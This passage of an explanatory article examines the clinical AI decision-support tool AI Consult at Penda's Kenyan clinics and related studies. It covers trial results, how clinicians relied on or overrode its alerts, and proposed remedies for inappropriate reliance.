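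The developers also had a financial interest in good results. Suchi Saria, the senior researcher behind TREWS, founded Bayesian Health, which sells this kind of software. Henry and colleagues list the company among their affiliations.

### AI Consult's coloured warnings

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one of them, Njeri, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope that suggested an infant had a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

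In the first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, helped by training and support from colleagues. But clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, so it could not catch mistakes they made when they felt confident.

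The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit without being asked. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The answer comes back in one of three colours:

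- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and the clinician can choose whether to read them.
- Red means a possible safety problem, and the clinician must view and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

A red alert is a soft stop. After acknowledging it, the clinician can change the plan or leave it as it is.

### Fewer errors, but no clear effect on patients

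Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the new version. For the other half, the software ran silently, so researchers could see which alerts it would have raised. The study covered almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 49%, so most of them remained. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

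These ratings have weaknesses. The physicians judged written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

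A more thorough test of the effects on patients' health began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

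| | Rollout study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Extra effort to increase use | Coaching and rankings from March | None added for the trial |
| Main outcome | Errors in clinicians' notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result with AI Consult | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% failed, compared with 2.0% without it |
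| Main funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. But the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it was too small to detect a modest improvement. An independent panel of physicians rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult more highly and did not link any serious harm to the tool, although the trial was also too small to rule out rare harms.

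The trial may understate the tool's effect because clinicians in both groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from one another, and some in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before. Even so, a reduction in written errors did not lead to a clear reduction in failed treatments.

OpenAI had the most obvious stake in the rollout study. Penda uses its model, and OpenAI paid for the work, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Penda also stood to gain from good results, and several of its staff co-wrote the study. The trial was more independent, since OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in its design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

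### What changed after coaching

At first, clinicians in the rollout study largely ignored the red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called "left in red". In the first month this share was 35% to 40%, about the same as in the group that could not see the alerts.

Penda responded by coaching clinicians, having respected colleagues promote the tool in each clinic, and discussing real cases where an alert had improved care. It also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their colleagues'. The left-in-red rate fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards.

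Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that alerts were arriving too late to be useful. Engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds and stopped the tool from recommending tests that the clinics did not have. Some of the early "overrides" may have been alerts that clinicians did not see in time. In one case from that first month, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and a breathing check. Red alerts were not reliably visible then, and investigators could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

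Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts also carries some of the same danger as naviHealth's target, because it rewards agreement with the software. When the final treatment alert was red, the reviewing physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits. In the other 32%, the clinician had apparently kept an acceptable plan, but the visit still counted against them. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. By the end of the study, the most compliant tenth of clinicians had a left-in-red rate of zero, which could reflect excellent care, obedience or both.

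Penda used the rankings for encouragement and coaching, and Korom and colleagues do not report that it punished anyone. A safer ranking would count only the red alerts that a reviewer judged correct.

### Whether clinicians rejected the right alerts

The later trial added no such incentives. Its panel of six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions justified.

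Outright rejection explains less than a third of this apparently widespread under-reliance. The panel disapproved of 716 decisions, but clinicians rejected all the advice in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the disapproved decisions they had followed some or all of it. A log that recorded only "accepted" or "overridden" would not show the most common problem, in which a clinician acts on one suggestion and leaves out another that matters.

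*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports more worrying results for the first version. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found that the AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115. Clinicians adopted at least part of that advice in 67 of them (58%). The physicians also found risks in the clinicians' own initial notes in 547 visits, and the AI's advice led clinicians to remove at least part of the risk in only 118 of those (22%). Taken at face value, these figures mean clinicians were more likely to follow harmful advice than good advice.

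Both percentages could instead reflect a less alarming habit of sticking with one's first decision. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases of harmful advice, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who "followed" such advice was keeping the original plan. The habit is still dangerous, because a mistake is harder to notice when the AI endorses it.

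### Remedies that increase trust or use

Giving people some control over an algorithm can make them much more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people who were not clinicians to predict students' scores on a standardised maths test, and offered a bonus for accuracy. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect.

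Among participants who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with about three-quarters of those who could make limited changes. In a second experiment, the share rose from 47% to 68% when participants could move each forecast by two percentile points. Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the model and it forecast better than they did.

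That last condition matters in a hospital, because the freedom to adjust would have drawn participants towards bad advice if the model had been worse than they were. The limits on adjustment also kept people from doing much damage, whereas a doctor who rejects a cancer warning reverses the answer completely. Closer medical equivalents would be letting a doctor change a suggested dose within a safe range, or letting a ward choose how sensitive its alerts are, as clinicians could with TREWS.

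Clinicians often say they want explanations. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, the 2026 survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, found that 79% agreed that understanding AI's outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The first answer was a prediction, because most respondents had never used AI in clinical practice and the study used mock alerts. The TREWS users, who had worked with a real system for months, said understanding its logic in an individual case would not change their decisions.

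Experiments only partly support using explanations to increase clinicians' trust in AI. Jackson and colleagues found ten studies of how explanations affected clinicians' attitudes to AI. Trust or related attitudes improved in four, worsened in three and did not change in three. Some of the declines were desirable because the explanation accompanied wrong advice.

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports lower override rates for more transparent AI diagnoses, but this result should carry almost no weight because a formula, not a clinician, accepted or overrode each diagnosis. The formula used the AI's rating of its own confidence, the length of its answer and how closely the answer matched the diagnosis on record. The AI also rated its own transparency, and the formula had a lower bar for accepting answers with a high transparency rating,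 so it favoured those answers from the start.

Some of the published numbers don't match either. The study gives an override rate of 73.9% for the least transparent diagnoses, but its count of 99 out of 157 is 63%. For the most confident diagnoses it gives 1.7%, but 390 out of 2,298 is 17%. The overall total suggests that the 390 should have been 40, which would make 1.7% correct. Correcting the numbers would not make the study a measure of clinicians' trust, because it describes a formula.

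### Remedies that improve judgment

A remedy improves appropriate reliance only if clinicians accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice. Few studies measure this. The best example so far is the June 2026 trial in which physicians did better when ChatGPT's advice came with a rating of its likely accuracy. Explanations have a poorer record, since they did not protect clinicians from the biased model that Jabbour and colleagues tested.

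Feedback on outcomes is promising but largely untested. Some TREWS users said they would act on earlier alerts if they had dismissed one and later learned that the patient had sepsis. A regular report on what happened after each alert could give clinicians this information, but it would also have to cover wrong alerts that they had accepted, or they would only learn to agree more often. None of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed tested feedback to clinicians about their performance. Penda's clinicians got feedback on whether they had met the software's criteria, which is only a rough guide to whether they were right.

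Involving staff can improve judgment indirectly, by removing the faults that make distrust reasonable. Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that the first version of AI Consult recommended drugs that were unavailable in Kenya and misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Local staff are well placed to notice such errors, and fixing them makes the system's advice more worth following.

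The direct evidence for involving clinicians in design is weaker. The commentary on TREWS attributes much of the system's success to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped to design it, but acknowledges that TREWS and Epic's model differ in several other ways. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) notes that developing a system with its users can make them more willing to use it, but its interviews concerned a tool that was not yet in use. Willingness is also a poor measure of success if the tool is bad, and staff who helped to build it may be slower to admit that it doesn't work.

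To test these remedies, a hospital could first run the software in silent mode, as Penda did, hiding its alerts from clinicians while reviewers judge a sample of them. It could then give some wards outcome feedback and others reliability ratings, and compare how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. If it didn't measure how often they accepted wrong advice, it couldn't distinguish a ward that had learned to use the tool well from one that accepted its advice without question.
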